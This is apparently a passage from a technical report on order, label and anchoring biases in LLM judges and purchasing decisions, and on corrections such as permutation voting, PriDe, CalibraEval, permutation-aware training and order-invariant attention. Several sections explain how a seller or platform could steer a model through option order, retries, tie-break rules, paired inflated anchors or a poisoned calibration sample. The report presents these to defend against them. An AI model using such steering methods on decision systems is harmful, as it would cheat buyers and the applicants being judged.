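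A few random orders may work as well as a full set of rotations. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that grade a single text by choosing from a list of scores with descriptions. Changing the order of this list altered which text came top for 15% to 41% of prompts. With ten judgements per text, random orders matched human ratings about as well as balanced rotations did. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from using ten, and five gave about 85%.

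The gain in accuracy from averaging depends on how biased the model is. In Xu and colleagues' study, averaging over orders helped mainly the strongly biased judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared one order with the average of both for 18 judges, and only Gemini 3 Flash became significantly more accurate, by 6.1 percentage points. Many buyers who pay to run both orders would therefore mainly be getting protection against someone who controls the order, and a single random shuffle could provide much of that protection at no extra cost.

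### Cheaper voting over permutations

Trying every permutation removes the effect of neighbours as well as position. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, reduced its cost with a cache. The question and background information are the same in every prompt, so the model processes them once, stores the result and reuses it for each order of the options. If the shared text has *q* tokens, the options have *o* tokens and the buyer tries *k* orders, the share of tokens saved is

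(*k* − 1) × *q* / (*k* × (*q* + *o*))

With 300 shared tokens, 100 tokens of options and 24 orders, voting takes 2,700 tokens instead of 9,600, or 72% fewer. The method saves most when a long document precedes a short list. It only works if the options come after the shared text, because a change early in the prompt changes how the model processes everything after it.

Guda and colleagues tested three small models on questions about telecommunications, medicine and school science. They used at most 24 orders, enough to cover every permutation of four options. For each order, they recorded the probability the model gave each option, then chose the option with the highest average. The table shows accuracy before and after voting.

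| Model | Telecoms | Medicine | Science (8 options) | Science (4 options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6% → 57.1% | 47.9% → 48.7% | 73.7% → 94.7% | 80.4% → 83.9% |
| Phi-2 | 25.7% → 32.8% | 35.9% → 36.9% | 63.0% → 93.3% | 55.2% → 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.4% → 51.6% | 37.0% → 38.4% | 48.9% → 83.7% | 51.8% → 53.7% |

Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve cases, most with eight options, but Phi-2 lost almost ten points on one set. A model's answers can be consistent but wrong. According to *Bits or permutations?*, Ok and colleagues likewise found that averaging over an order and its reversal sometimes makes a model consistently choose the same wrong option.

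The researchers' measure of order bias fell to zero on every set. With four options it had to, because the average covers all 24 possible orders. With eight options, 24 orders are a tiny sample of the 40,320 possible, so a different sample could still give a different answer.

The cache cut token use by 36% to 55% compared with ordinary voting. Even with a saving of half, 24 orderings use as many tokens as 12 ordinary calls. A company might accept this for a large contract but not for routine office supplies. Retraining the model can avoid the extra calls, but it requires the ability to change the model's weights.

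Voting also helps less than a simple calculation suggests. If each order gave the right answer 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 68% of the time. But *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the errors can be correlated, because every vote comes from the same model given the same options. If a model always picks the first of two offers and each order is used equally often, the vote is tied no matter how many votes are added.

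### When the orders disagree

Disagreement between orders is a useful warning that a verdict may be wrong. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, had four small open models compare 534 pairs of answers with known winners. When swapping the answers changed a model's verdict, the original verdict had been right only 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% when the verdict stayed the same. In a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the same order never changed a verdict, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts.

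Some disagreements are only random variation, like the verdicts that changed on identical prompts in the test of typed models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that between about 3% and 8% of verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro vary this way.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses four calls, one for each combination of two prompt wordings and two option orders. If the votes split evenly, their pattern shows whether the model kept choosing the same position or whether the two wordings led to different winners. The paper also calculates a break-even cost, above which a single call is better.

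The software still has to do something with a tie. The obvious rule is to toss a coin, but this makes the second call almost pointless. If the better offer wins with probability *p*₁ from first place and *p*₂ from second, its total chance is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ½ × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)] = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2

That is the same chance it has with one random order, but it takes twice as many calls. The extra call improves the decision only if a disagreement is settled by something better than a coin toss, such as the log-odds, a stronger model or a human review.

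Using a coin toss when the two orders produce different winners can also help a much weaker offer, even if its seller manipulates nothing. Suppose the merit gap is 3 and the bias is 5. Without the bias, the weaker offer would win 5% of the time. With it, the two orders produce different winners in 88% of cases, and the weaker offer gets 44% of the sales after the coin toss.

Other tie-breaking rules can be worse, because a seller may be able to meet their conditions. If the lower price wins a tie, the weaker seller can undercut its rival by a cent and take all 88%, as much as it would get by controlling the order. If the company keeps its current supplier after a tie, that supplier gets the same advantage. A buyer should therefore count ties before choosing a tie-breaking rule, and treat a high rate of ties as a sign that the model can't make the comparison.

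A tie between two answers can reflect equal quality or hide a difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) draws this distinction for prompts that tell judges to ignore presentation. Scoring answers separately can also create ties when the scores are too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs in which one answer was better. When it compared the two answers directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was 78.5% accurate. Direct comparison can therefore break such ties, but the order of the candidates can then affect the result again.

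### The April 2026 comparison of judge strategies

Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in LLM judges. The paper shares its title, *Judging the Judges*, with earlier work by Shi and colleagues. One method was to present the two answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differed. Soumik tested it on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where people had judged answers to general questions, and about 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. The table shows how often each judge matched the correct or human verdict.

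| Judge | MT-Bench: one order | Both orders | LLMBar: one order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Using both orders improved agreement on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points but reduced it on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. (The paper's text gives the LLMBar loss as 3 to 13 points, which doesn't match its table.) Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on MT-Bench was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

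The rule for ties explains much of this contrast. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the five judges called only 3% or 4% ties when asked in one order. Asking in both orders raised their rate to between 13% and 21%, closer to the human rate. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error. When the two orders gave opposite winners, one of them was right, so a coin toss would have recovered half of those cases. The loss therefore doesn't show that the judges became worse.

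The second order was more useful with a better prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4 also had to score five criteria and reason step by step, its agreement on MT-Bench rose to 69.5%, and ties fell from 33% to 12%. On LLMBar, step-by-step reasoning in a single order raised agreement from 74% to 87%.

Soumik recommends step-by-step reasoning and advises against swapping for adversarial or high-stakes evaluation. This advice is reasonable for the tie rule, but it doesn't apply directly to cases where someone controls the order. Nobody manipulated the order in these tests, and the judges had almost no position bias when the two answers were identical, so swapping had little to correct. The tests also date from April to June 2025, and all five judges are now old models.

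### Who should do the shuffling

The buyer's own software should shuffle the options after the last step that an attacker can influence. A buyer can't rely on a platform's promise to list its offers in random order if the platform profits from the result. An agent that reads a screenshot can't easily rearrange the page, so its software would first have to extract the listings as text. If offers or reports arrive one at a time, the software has to wait for all of them before it shuffles, or a fast seller can still win before the others arrive.

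The random order must also be unpredictable. If the software derives it from the time or the order number, a seller might time a bid to get a favourable position. A client could also exploit retries. In the first example, the weaker offer Y wins 40% of decisions under a random order. If a client can resubmit the same request with a fresh shuffle, Y has a 92% chance of winning at least once in five attempts, and the client could keep that result. The service can prevent this by storing the order and the answer for each decision and returning the same answer to a repeated request.

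Randomizing the final choice among suitable options, as in the tool experiment described earlier, needs the same protection, because in both cases whoever controls the random numbers can control the result.

### Why shuffling leaves anchors in place

Shuffling cancels a bias when the offer it favours depends on the order of the options. It doesn't cancel the effect of an anchor above the list, which favours the same offer in every order. Suppose X is again better by 0.5 and the bias towards first place is 1, but someone has added a reference price that makes Y look like a bargain and shifts the log-odds by 2 towards Y.

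| Order | Calculation | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5 | 38% |
| X second | 0.5 − 1 − 2 = −2.5 | 8% |
| Average of the log-odds | −1.5 | 18% |

Averaging has removed the position bias completely, but X still gets 18% instead of 62%. Before the attacker added the anchor, the model's preferred offer changed with the order, so the buyer could have seen that the choice was close. Now the model prefers Y in both orders, so the decision passes the swap test and looks more reliable than it did before the attack.

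## Correcting the model's probabilities and retraining the model

Asking the same question with the options in several orders requires several model calls for every decision. A company can avoid most of the extra calls by measuring the model's bias on a small sample and removing it from later answers. If the company has the model's weights, it can also train the model to be less biased or change how the model processes a list of options.

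### Dividing out the label prior

Zheng and colleagues published a correction called PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation) alongside their 2023 diagnosis of label bias. It relies on the formula given earlier, in which a label's probability is proportional to the label's prior times the model's belief about the option's content. PriDe has four steps:

1. Take a small random sample of decisions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation, moving the options while the letters stay in place.
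2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has carried every letter once, so the content terms add up to the same total for each letter and only the prior differs.
3. Turn these averages back into probabilities that add up to 1, and average the resulting priors over the sample.
4. For every other decision, ask once, divide each letter's probability by its prior and rescale.

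The last step is

corrected(option *i*) ∝ observed(label *i*) / prior(label *i*)

Suppose the sample gives a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and in a new decision the model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the choice flips from A to B. With two options, PriDe is equivalent to moving the cut-off for choosing A, in this case from a raw probability of 0.5 to 0.7.

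For 1,000 decisions with four options each, PriDe needs 1,150 calls with a 5% sample, while rotating every decision needs 4,000. The estimated priors were stable for samples of 2% to 20%. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually the model's second choice, as one would expect if the prior mainly affects the answer when the top options are nearly tied.

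Zheng and colleagues scored PriDe by how evenly a model's accuracy was spread across the answer letters, which measures average bias. In their closest test to a deliberate attack, they moved every correct answer to the same position, but they ran this test on uncorrected models.

### Measuring the bias with an empty question

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed contextual calibration, the forerunner of PriDe, for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave the models a few worked examples followed by a case to classify. Changing only the order of the examples could move a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Whoever arranges the examples in a prompt can therefore also steer the answer.

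To measure a prompt's bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the case with a content-free text, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should rate this text 50% positive, but in their example GPT-3 rated it 61.8% positive. They then divided the model's later probabilities by these baseline ones, as PriDe does with its prior. A review that the model rates 60% positive drops to 48% and is classified as negative. The method needs only a few extra calls per prompt and raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

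Using a dummy input to correct the model's probabilities can introduce a new error, because the dummy input may itself make one answer more likely. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the model leans towards "yes", apparently because the two texts match. The correction then penalizes "yes" in real cases, where that bias doesn't occur.

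### A learned correction for LLM judges

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, designed a correction for judges that compare two answers. They argue that label priors and content may not combine by simple multiplication, so they learn a curve *g* that converts the raw probability of the letter A into a corrected one. Each comparison in the calibration sample runs in three arrangements. Let *s*₀ be the probability of A in the original, *s*₁ its probability when the two lines change places but each answer keeps its letter, and *s*₂ its probability when the answers change places under fixed letters. The curve minimizes the sum, over the sample, of

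[*g*(*s*₀) + *g*(*s*₂) − 1]² + [*g*(*s*₀) − *g*(*s*₁)]² − ½ × [*g*(*s*₀) − *g*(*s*₂)]²

The first term is zero if an answer keeps its probability when its letter changes, and the second is zero if it keeps its probability when its position changes. The third stops the curve from setting every probability to 50%, which would be consistent but useless. The method needs comparisons but not their correct answers. With GPT-3.5, a tenth of the data gave more than 85% of the improvement.

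The table shows how well verdicts agreed across the arrangements, measured by Fleiss's kappa and averaged over three test sets. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | No correction | Contextual calibration | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
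| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration made every judge less consistent, probably because the model's response to two empty answers is a poor guide to its response to two real ones. CalibraEval helped every judge on average, but added only 0.4 points for GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o improved consistency by 37 points, far more than any correction did. The tests swapped answers in fixed test sets and did not include arrangements chosen to favour one answer.

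### What a single correction leaves behind

Correcting for the average bias can remove that average but leave individual decisions just as easy to steer. Suppose a judge compares two pairs of answers and gives the letter A a probability of 80% in the first pair and 60% in the second, regardless of which answer is labelled A. PriDe would estimate an average prior of 70% for A.

| Pair | Raw probability of A in both orders | Corrected probability of A | Winner |
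|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 63% | Whichever answer comes first |
| 2 | 60% | 39% | Whichever answer comes second |

Before the correction, A won every time. Now A and B win equally often, so the average measured bias falls to zero, but the order still decides both verdicts. Someone who can test different orders would find that the first position wins for one pair and the second position wins for the other. CalibraEval has the same limit because its curve always rises, so for a two-way choice it also amounts to one cut-off for all cases.

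Zheng, Yuan and colleagues report results that fit this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B picked the same winner in both orders for only 16.2% of the difficult pairs in JudgeBench after correction with PriDe, and 15.7% after correction with CalibraEval. Random choice would give 50%, so order was still deciding most of these verdicts. On the easier MT-Bench, the corrections raised consistency from 25.2% to 46.2% and 42.1%, still below 50%.

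The problem is worse if the direction of the bias depends on the task, as it did when GPT-5.4 mini compared texts for readability and then compared student essays. A correction measured on the readability task would increase the bias in its essay verdicts.

### What the corrections need to keep working

All three methods need the probability of each label. The decision services described earlier return these probabilities for every option, but a chat model may return only text. GPT-3.5 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so Zheng and colleagues generated 100 answers per prompt and counted them. This is expensive, and a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the model reasons before it answers, the label's probability may be close to 100% by the time it writes the letter. With two options, dividing 99% by a prior of 70% and 1% by a prior of 30%, then rescaling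 the results to total 100%, gives the first option 98%. The correction therefore doesn't change the answer, even if the bias has influenced the reasoning.

The prior also has to stay the same between measurement and use. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made Llama-30B favour the letter C, which it had avoided without them. PriDe's priors transferred fairly well between exam subjects, but accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, and Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring again when the type of question changes. The prior should also be measured again after a model update, because an outdated correction can be worse than none. If an update turns a 70% preference for A into a 70% preference for B, the model has a 30% chance of choosing A when both options are equally good, and the old correction would cut this to 16%.

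PriDe also requires each option label to keep its position. The label A always comes first in the sample PriDe uses to estimate its prior, so the prior mixes label bias with position bias. If someone later puts B above A, the estimated prior no longer fits the prompt.

An attacker may also be able to influence the calibration sample. PriDe's rotations stop them from doing this by submitting strong options under one letter, but the attacker could submit cases in which the model's bias is unusually large. Suppose the prior for A is 70% in honest cases and 95% in the attacker's cases, which make up a fifth of the sample. The average rises to 75%, and every decision in which A has a raw probability between 70% and 75% goes to B instead of A. A company can guard against this hypothetical attack by calibrating on cases it has written itself, although these may differ from its real decisions.

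### Rewarding the same choice in every order

Training can reduce the bias itself, so no later correction is needed. In March 2026, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In ordinary GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Ordinary GRPO can fail to correct order bias at all. If a judge always picks the first of two answers, its verdicts on a prompt are all right when the better answer comes first and all wrong when it comes second. In either case, every verdict on that prompt earns the same reward. No reward differs from the prompt's average, so the judge learns nothing.

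Permutation-aware GRPO puts the verdicts from both orders into one group. The right verdicts are now above the group's average and the wrong ones below it, so training discourages the habit of picking the first answer. The method also adds a reward of 1 when the model chooses the same answer in both orders and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. A correct verdict earns another 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Leaving aside small rewards for format and length, the totals are:

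| Verdicts in the two orders | Reward in each order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | +2 and +2 | +4 |
| One right, one wrong | 0 and −2 | −2 |
| Both wrong | 0 and 0 | 0 |

A judge that is wrong in both orders thus gets a higher reward than a judge that is right in only one order. This makes sense if the aim is to remove the influence of order, but a model can earn part of the reward by becoming consistently wrong.

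For questions with four options, the group contains the four rotations of the original order and its reverse. The researchers trained three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on human comparisons of chatbot answers and on exam questions. They kept only questions where Llama-3.1-8B had changed its answer with the order. They then tested the models on four sets of paired answers and three sets of multiple-choice questions, using every possible order.

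The table shows consistency for Llama-3.1-8B. In the first four rows, which cover paired answers, consistency is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders. For multiple choice, it is the share of the 24 orders that produce the model's most common answer. The first column shows the original model's consistency when it reasons step by step, which is a fairer baseline than the direct answers in the paper's main comparison.

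| Test set | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 68.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 48.5% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 61.3% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 76.2% | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| GPQA | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.2% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 74.3% | 77.9% | 81.9% |

Permutation-aware training improved consistency on all seven sets and raised accuracy by 3.5 to 18.1 points. On five of the sets, however, ordinary GRPO alone produced more than half of the gain in consistency, so much of the benefit came from training on the task. The new method was also sometimes less accurate than ordinary GRPO. For example, Qwen3-32B scored 59.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 61.4% after ordinary GRPO.

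The method requires access to the weights. It also takes a lot of computation, because the model writes eight answers for each order of every training question. Using all 24 orders instead of five improved the result on TinyMMLU by only two points and took nearly five times as much computation. After training, each decision needs only one call.

The tests included orders that the model had not seen in training, but the results are averages, and an attacker can pick the most favourable order. A consistency of 92.9% on ARC-Challenge means that between one and two of the 24 orders produce a different answer on an average question. On GPQA, about ten do. The trained model is also less consistent on types of arrangement that were not part of its training. On PreferenceBench, it kept 87.2% of its verdicts after an ordinary swap, the kind used in training, compared with the 62.8% mentioned earlier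 when only the letters moved. A company that trains a model this way should include every arrangement that an outsider could produce.

### Ranking fifteen résumés at once

Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, combined retraining with changes to how the model reads a list. Their system, L3TR, puts a job posting and 15 résumés labelled A to O in one prompt and ranks the applicants by the probability of each letter. It differs from an ordinary fine-tuned model in three ways:

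- Most tokens in a résumé can't attend to the other résumés. Only its first ten tokens can, and these carry the information that the model uses to compare applicants.
- Every résumé gets position numbers as if it came directly after the job posting, so the last one is no further from the posting than the first.
- During training, the labels come at random from a large set, so the model has less opportunity to learn a preference for any of them.

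L3TR can also divide each letter's probability by its average over 100 sample cases, much like PriDe.

To test the system, Du and Liu moved the matching résumé through all 15 places and shuffled the letters, so that only position could have a consistent effect. For each place, they averaged 1 divided by the rank the model gave the matching résumé, which yields 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. This score varied by 0.208 between the best and worst places for an ordinary fine-tuned model, and by 0.014 for L3TR. The ordinary model's apparent preference for the first place disappeared when the letters were shuffled, because it was largely a preference for the letter A.

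L3TR was also more accurate than the ordinary fine-tuned model, ranking the matching résumé first in 79.5% of cases compared with 70.5%. Dividing out the prior raised L3TR's figure to 80.3%. The system needs open weights, and the main tests used a model with 6 billion parameters.

Moving one résumé through every position covers much of what an operator could do to favour an applicant, so this test is closer to deliberate steering than an average over random orders. But Du and Liu drew the other 14 résumés at random from people who had not been matched with the job, so most were probably much weaker. The test therefore included few similar applicants, between whom order matters most. Du and Liu also kept the other résumés in the same relative order, so they did not search for the arrangement that would help the target most.

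One of their additions is a simple program that sorts the résumés by how closely their words match the job posting before the model reads the list. The sorting is meant to help because most models do better when the right candidate comes early, but it could also let applicants move up by copying phrases from the posting. With L3TR, it raised the share of correct first choices by only 0.2 points, so a company that has already removed most of the position bias loses little by leaving it out.

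### Designs that cannot use the order

Some designs make it mathematically impossible for the order of the options to affect the answer. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) achieved this with Set-Based Prompting, in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*. Attention is a weighted sum over tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The order of the options affects the output only through the position numbers and the causal mask, which lets later options draw on earlier ones. Set-Based Prompting starts every option at the same position number and stops options from attending to each other. Any two orders then produce the same sums in every layer, and therefore the same output.

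This proof shows that every order gives the same result, so the method doesn't need to be tested against an attacker who chooses the order. But the proof holds only if the options have no letters or numbers, since labels such as "1" and "2" would reveal the order. The method also needs custom code for each family of models, and the model can't compare options while it reads them.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found modest losses in their own tests. On exam questions, Llama 2 models scored about the same as with a typical option order, and Llama 3 models about the same as with the worst order. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) measured much larger losses with Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested two designs that let the options attend to each other. Both designs place each option last in the list when processing its tokens. PINE, the earlier design, orders the other options by their similarity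 to that option. RoToR sorts all the options once, alphabetically by default, and arranges them in a circle.

The table shows the model's accuracy on two tasks. In the first, the model had to find a fact in one of several passages, and the table also shows how accuracy ranged across the positions of the right passage. The second was answering exam questions, where accuracy is averaged over the possible orders.

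| Design | 10 passages | 30 passages | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50.2–54.7% | 51.5–55.6% | 65.5% |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5% | 14.1% | 31.6% |
| PINE | 58.6–59.0% | 53.7–54.8% | 63.6% |
| RoToR | 61.4–61.6% | 59.0–59.5% | 62.8% |

With 30 passages, Set-Based Prompting had exactly the same accuracy wherever the right passage was placed, but it was wrong 86% of the time. Its poor result on exam questions may be partly due to the format, because McIlroy-Young and colleagues had removed the option letters, whereas Yoon and colleagues scored the letters A to D. RoToR beat the unmodified model on passages but scored 2.7 points lower than it on exam questions. The order of the options matters in some of those questions, such as those whose last option is "none of the above".

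PINE's guarantee can fail in practice. The similarity scores are so close that rounding makes many of them equal, and PINE then breaks the ties using the original order. With 30 passages, only 17 scores were distinct on average. RoToR has a tie only if two passages are identical, and it took 43% less time than PINE on the same task.

To recover the lost accuracy, Yoon and colleagues also ran the unmodified model and took whichever answer had the higher probability, after adding 0.2 to the unmodified model's probability. This raised average accuracy on exam questions to 65.7%. But this gives up the protection, because an attacker can look for an order in which the unmodified model is confident in the answer they want.

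RoToR's alphabetical sorting protects a buyer from a platform that controls the order of the options. But the model still reads them in sorted order when it writes its answer, so sellers can influence their place through their wording. RoToR works with any fixed sorting rule, so the buyer could sort by a code computed from each option's text and a secret key. The same options would still produce the same order, but sellers could not predict their place in it.

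## Keeping anchors out of the judgement

A buyer can cancel position bias by comparing two offers in both orders, so that each gets the better slot once. Anchoring by a single number can't be cancelled this way. If the prompt contains a supplier's quote of $130,000, replacing it with another figure only introduces a different anchor. Deleting the quote may discard evidence, since the supplier knows its own costs.

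The anchoring index doesn't separate bias from sensible use of evidence, so measuring the effect doesn't solve this problem. The buyer can still keep the number from the model, try to change how the model treats it, or control when the model sees it.

### Removing the number beforehand

Software can leave an earlier score or a price out of the prompt if it has no bearing on the decision. Telling the model to disregard it is not a substitute, as Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and in a blind version that mentioned neither. The table shows how far, in log-odds, the models' answers were from their answers to the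 blind version.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Plus an instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Plus an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Plus a request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Plus a redacted copy, and a request to judge only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' average preference for some groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Even a redacted copy didn't help while the original was still in the conversation. The reliable method was to send only the redacted text to a fresh instance of the model.

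The models did not reliably redact the text themselves. When GPT-4.1 could consult a fresh copy of itself, it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its requests to the copy, depending on the instruction. The models also sometimes overrode the copy's answer. A company should therefore use ordinary software to remove the information and treat the fresh copy's answer as final. Christian and Mazor tested race, gender and users' opinions, not numbers, but a number also can't anchor a model that never receives it.

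Numbers can leak in less obvious ways than pronouns. If software deletes a quote of $130,000 but leaves a sentence about a 10% deposit of $13,000, the model can calculate the total. An earlier score can also leave traces. In one of the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, just calling a text a revision lowered GPT-4.1's score. It is therefore safer to list the fields allowed in the prompt than the fields to delete.

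The same applies when a model scores several bids one after another in a single conversation, because the first score is in the prompt when it judges the second bid. Scoring each bid in a fresh context prevents this, though it can produce more ties, as described earlier.

### Telling the model to ignore the number

When a number has to stay in the prompt, the simplest defence is to tell the model to disregard it. Lou and Sun (2024) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* with questions from a forecasting game. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a prediction of either 60°F or 76°F.

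They tried four remedies on the 12 questions in which the prompt gave a prediction like this as the anchor and attributed it to an expert. The table gives the median anchoring index for those questions, calculated from average answers.

| Remedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Reason step by step | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| State general principles first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ignore the expert's answer | 0.91 | 0.97 |
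| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.94 | 0.86 |

An expert's prediction may deserve a lot of weight, so the first row doesn't prove that the models were biased. The fourth row is harder to explain this way, because a model that follows an instruction to ignore a number should have an index near zero, however good the number is. The instruction described the number as an expert's answer, which may have made the number more persuasive.

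Both models are old, and later tests of warnings have had mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning protected GPT-4.1's compliance verdicts better than its scores.

### Getting the model to reason

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested a wider range of remedies with a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors. In 60 of them, the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, then estimates the quantity. The other 40 mention an irrelevant number first, such as the number of socks in a drawer before a question about trees in the Amazon.

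The researchers normally asked each question 100 times with each anchor, or with and without the irrelevant number. They counted a question as anchored if the shift was both statistically significant and large. A large shift meant an anchoring index above 0.4 for questions with anchors, or an average change of more than 20% in the answer for questions with an irrelevant number.

The share of anchored questions across the 11 models ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode to 60.5% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers then tried their remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of anchored questions in those tests.

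| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B: higher or lower | Llama-3.1-8B: irrelevant number | Qwen2.5-7B: higher or lower | Qwen2.5-7B: irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Prompt to think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background facts | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Second attempt at the answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Training on unanchored answers | 38.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 27.5% |
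| Contrasting early and final layers | 36.7–38.3% | 38.9% | 40.0–43.3% | 35.0% |
| Own criteria first | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

No remedy removed the anchoring effect, and several made it worse. The background facts could include their own numbers, such as the number of British households for a question about plastic waste, and these may have acted as new anchors. The training results understate the effect of training because they include the original, untreated results for the questions used in training.

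The most successful remedy was to prompt the model, after it had seen the anchor, to work out how it would judge the question without any reference value and then answer again. This halved the share of anchored questions of the first type for Llama and lowered it for Qwen, but raised the share for irrelevant numbers in both models. Overall, Llama's rate fell from 34.7% to 24.7%, while Qwen's rose from 40.0% to 40.8%. A buyer would therefore need to know which kind of anchor to expect before using this remedy.

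The reasoning models in the study did best overall, but they were also among the largest. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, was anchored on 27.3% of the questions, close to the 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* addresses this problem by comparing each reasoning model with a close relative that doesn't reason, or with the same model with reasoning turned off. Across six biases, reasoning models were not reliably less biased in any of the four model families, and anchoring persisted at every length of reasoning observed.

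Raising a model's reasoning limit may achieve little, because the model may not reason for much longer. In that study, raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased Claude Haiku 4.5's average reasoning only from 437 to 620 tokens, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit. The study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. Such a benefit might explain why Takenami and colleagues found reasoning models harder to anchor in negotiations.

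A one-line instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five of the study's anchoring questions, but the reduction was only about a tenth of the average effect and was not statistically significant.

### Supplying or requesting several numbers

Another approach is to show the model a second reference value that biases it in the opposite direction. Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 both expert predictions at once. On the Ottawa question, GPT-4 answered 68°F without any prediction. Its average answer was about 61°F with the low prediction, 76°F with the high one and 68.5°F with both. On eight of the 12 questions, the answer with both predictions was close to the answer with neither.

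On the other four, both predictions pulled the answer in the same direction. In one, GPT-4 answered 16 without a prediction, about 20 and 23 with each prediction alone, and 22 with both. The method works only if the reference values lie on either side of the right answer, which the buyer doesn't know. A seller could exploit this by presenting two inflated prices as a balanced range. Even the apparently unanchored answer to the Ottawa question may not have been independent, because it was exactly the previous Sunday's temperature, which was still in the prompt.

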